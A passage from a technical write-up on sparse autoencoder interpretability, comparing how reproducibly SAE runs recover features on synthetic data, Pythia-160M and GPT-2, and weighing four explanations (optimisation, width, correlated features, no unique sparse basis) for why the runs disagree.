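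The TopK row fits their account. Its dictionaries are poor, and greedy search raises the agreement only from 8 atoms to 12. Better inference helps only once the dictionary is roughly right. But the two problems are connected, because the encoder determines which atoms each training example updates. A poor encoder can therefore produce a poor dictionary, and changing the encoder later won't repair it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned better atoms in small problems by using FISTA during dictionary training, but that method also failed when the number of features grew large.

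Nelson and colleagues' data are easy in two respects. First, the nonzero coefficients are similar in size, which is the easiest case for a one-step encoder. They drew 4,096 normal values for each code and kept the 40 largest in magnitude, so nearly all the nonzero coefficients have magnitudes between 2.6 and 3.7. Second, the supports are independent of the atoms' geometry. When the true atoms formed clusters, the best design still agreed on about 37 of 40 active atoms, but the code difference rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

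*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports less encouraging results from other synthetic experiments. Three of four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though their settings matched the data.

On Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder reduced both reconstruction error and agreement. Compared with the same SAE without it, the mean cosine fell from 0.858 to 0.797, and the number of shared active atoms fell from 28 to 22. Greedy search also produced less agreement than the SAE's own encoder for all four designs. Something about real activations prevents the agreement that the same method achieves on synthetic data.

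### Four explanations for the disagreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features as those amounts grow, under several assumptions, including that training approaches the best possible solution and that all the best solutions share one set of features. If runs differ because training falls short of the best solution, the cause is optimisation. Better training can't make the runs agree if the best solutions themselves have different features. The other two explanations in the table concern what the best solution looks like when the SAE is too small or the features are correlated.

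| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Optimisation: runs stop at different local optima | Better training brings runs together, and lower error goes with more agreement |
| Too little width: the model has more features than the SAE has atoms | Common features are stable, and wider SAEs find more of them |
| Correlated features: SAEs merge features that occur together | The learned atoms change with the training data |
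| No unique sparse basis: many dictionaries fit equally well | Unstable atoms span the same subspace in every run, and disagreement persists however good the training |

**Optimisation.** Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's nonconvex loss, which has many local optima. Nelson and colleagues also attribute the multistep encoder's results to optimisation. Longer training increases agreement, which supports this view. The GPT-2 study also provides evidence that more reproducible solutions exist. It pooled atoms from many runs, built an SAE from the ones that reappeared most often, and tuned it on about 2 million tokens. This SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one but had more stable atoms.

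However, tuning made some of those atoms less reproducible, so the training objective leads away from the stable solution. More training does not fully solve the problem either. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable fraction levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The multistep encoder also reached a lower error with less agreement between runs. If runs differed only because they had stopped too early, agreement should have risen as error fell.

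Valentin and colleagues offer indirect evidence that SAEs are not poorly optimised. Their very different algorithm scores about as well as SAEs on benchmarks, so they conclude that SAEs already find strong solutions. But SAEs with some components frozen at random values also score about as well, so similar scores don't show that two methods found the same features, or that either is close to the best solution.

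Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with too few atoms to represent every true feature can still recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is suitable and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of the features that do not fit. In their experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the atoms in SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in each of five larger SAEs, up to width 131,072.

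Like the other theorems, this one guarantees much less than was measured. If feature frequencies fall as the inverse square of rank and the unknown constant is 1, the theorem covers only the √4,096 = 64 most common atoms, or 1.6 per cent of the total.

The stability of frequent features and the growing number of stable atoms in wider SAEs both fit this explanation. But too much width also causes disagreement. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. The true features and their best-matching atoms had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, but atoms matched between two runs averaged only 0.77, because each run had several acceptable choices for the same feature. With 80 atoms for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. A language model's true number of features is unknown, so we can't tell from low agreement alone whether an SAE is too narrow or too wide.

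**Correlated features.** An SAE can use fewer atoms by merging features that often occur together into what Peng and colleagues call "molecules". They found one atom in a small SAE that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, while a larger SAE had separate atoms for these. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their atoms, so the training data affect which atoms an SAE learns.

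Merging alone would make features wrong rather than unstable, since training on the same data favors the same merger in every run. Correlation causes instability only when several ways of merging the features are equally good. Peng and colleagues describe such a case, in which a feature never occurs without its parent, as "poodle" never occurs without "dog". One can then subtract any positive multiple of the parent's atom from the child's and increase the parent's coefficient to compensate, without changing the reconstruction, the sparsity or the tokens on which each atom is active.

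If this were the main source of disagreement, features should match better by activation than by direction, but in their comparison across widths the features did not. Of the features in the width-4,096 SAEs, 60 and 66 per cent persisted by activation, against 73 and 69 per cent by direction.

The GPT-2 study favours the explanation that there is no unique sparse basis, and demonstrates it on synthetic data. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions with k = 8, and 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, even though the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3. The 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Here the theory does predict the failure, because features in a plane violate the spark condition at k = 2.

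In the real SAEs, the unstable atoms of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. But that subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions contains 59 per cent of a vector's squared length on average. The overlap between runs is evidence of shared structure, but not of a few small planes like the one in the synthetic model. The paper cautions that this mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

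It could also explain why a better encoder reduced agreement on Pythia-160M. If many codes fit an activation about equally well, a more flexible encoder can produce more of them.

Some atoms are absent from some runs, but this probably explains only part of the disagreement between codes. In the GPT-2 study, about 1,600 atoms were unstable, and each was active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, so they supplied about three of the 64 active features on an average token. In the small case, 17 of 40 active features differ. If the atoms there behave similarly, most of those differences involve atoms that reappear in at least some other runs, and the codes disagree partly because the two encoders choose differently among atoms that both dictionaries contain.
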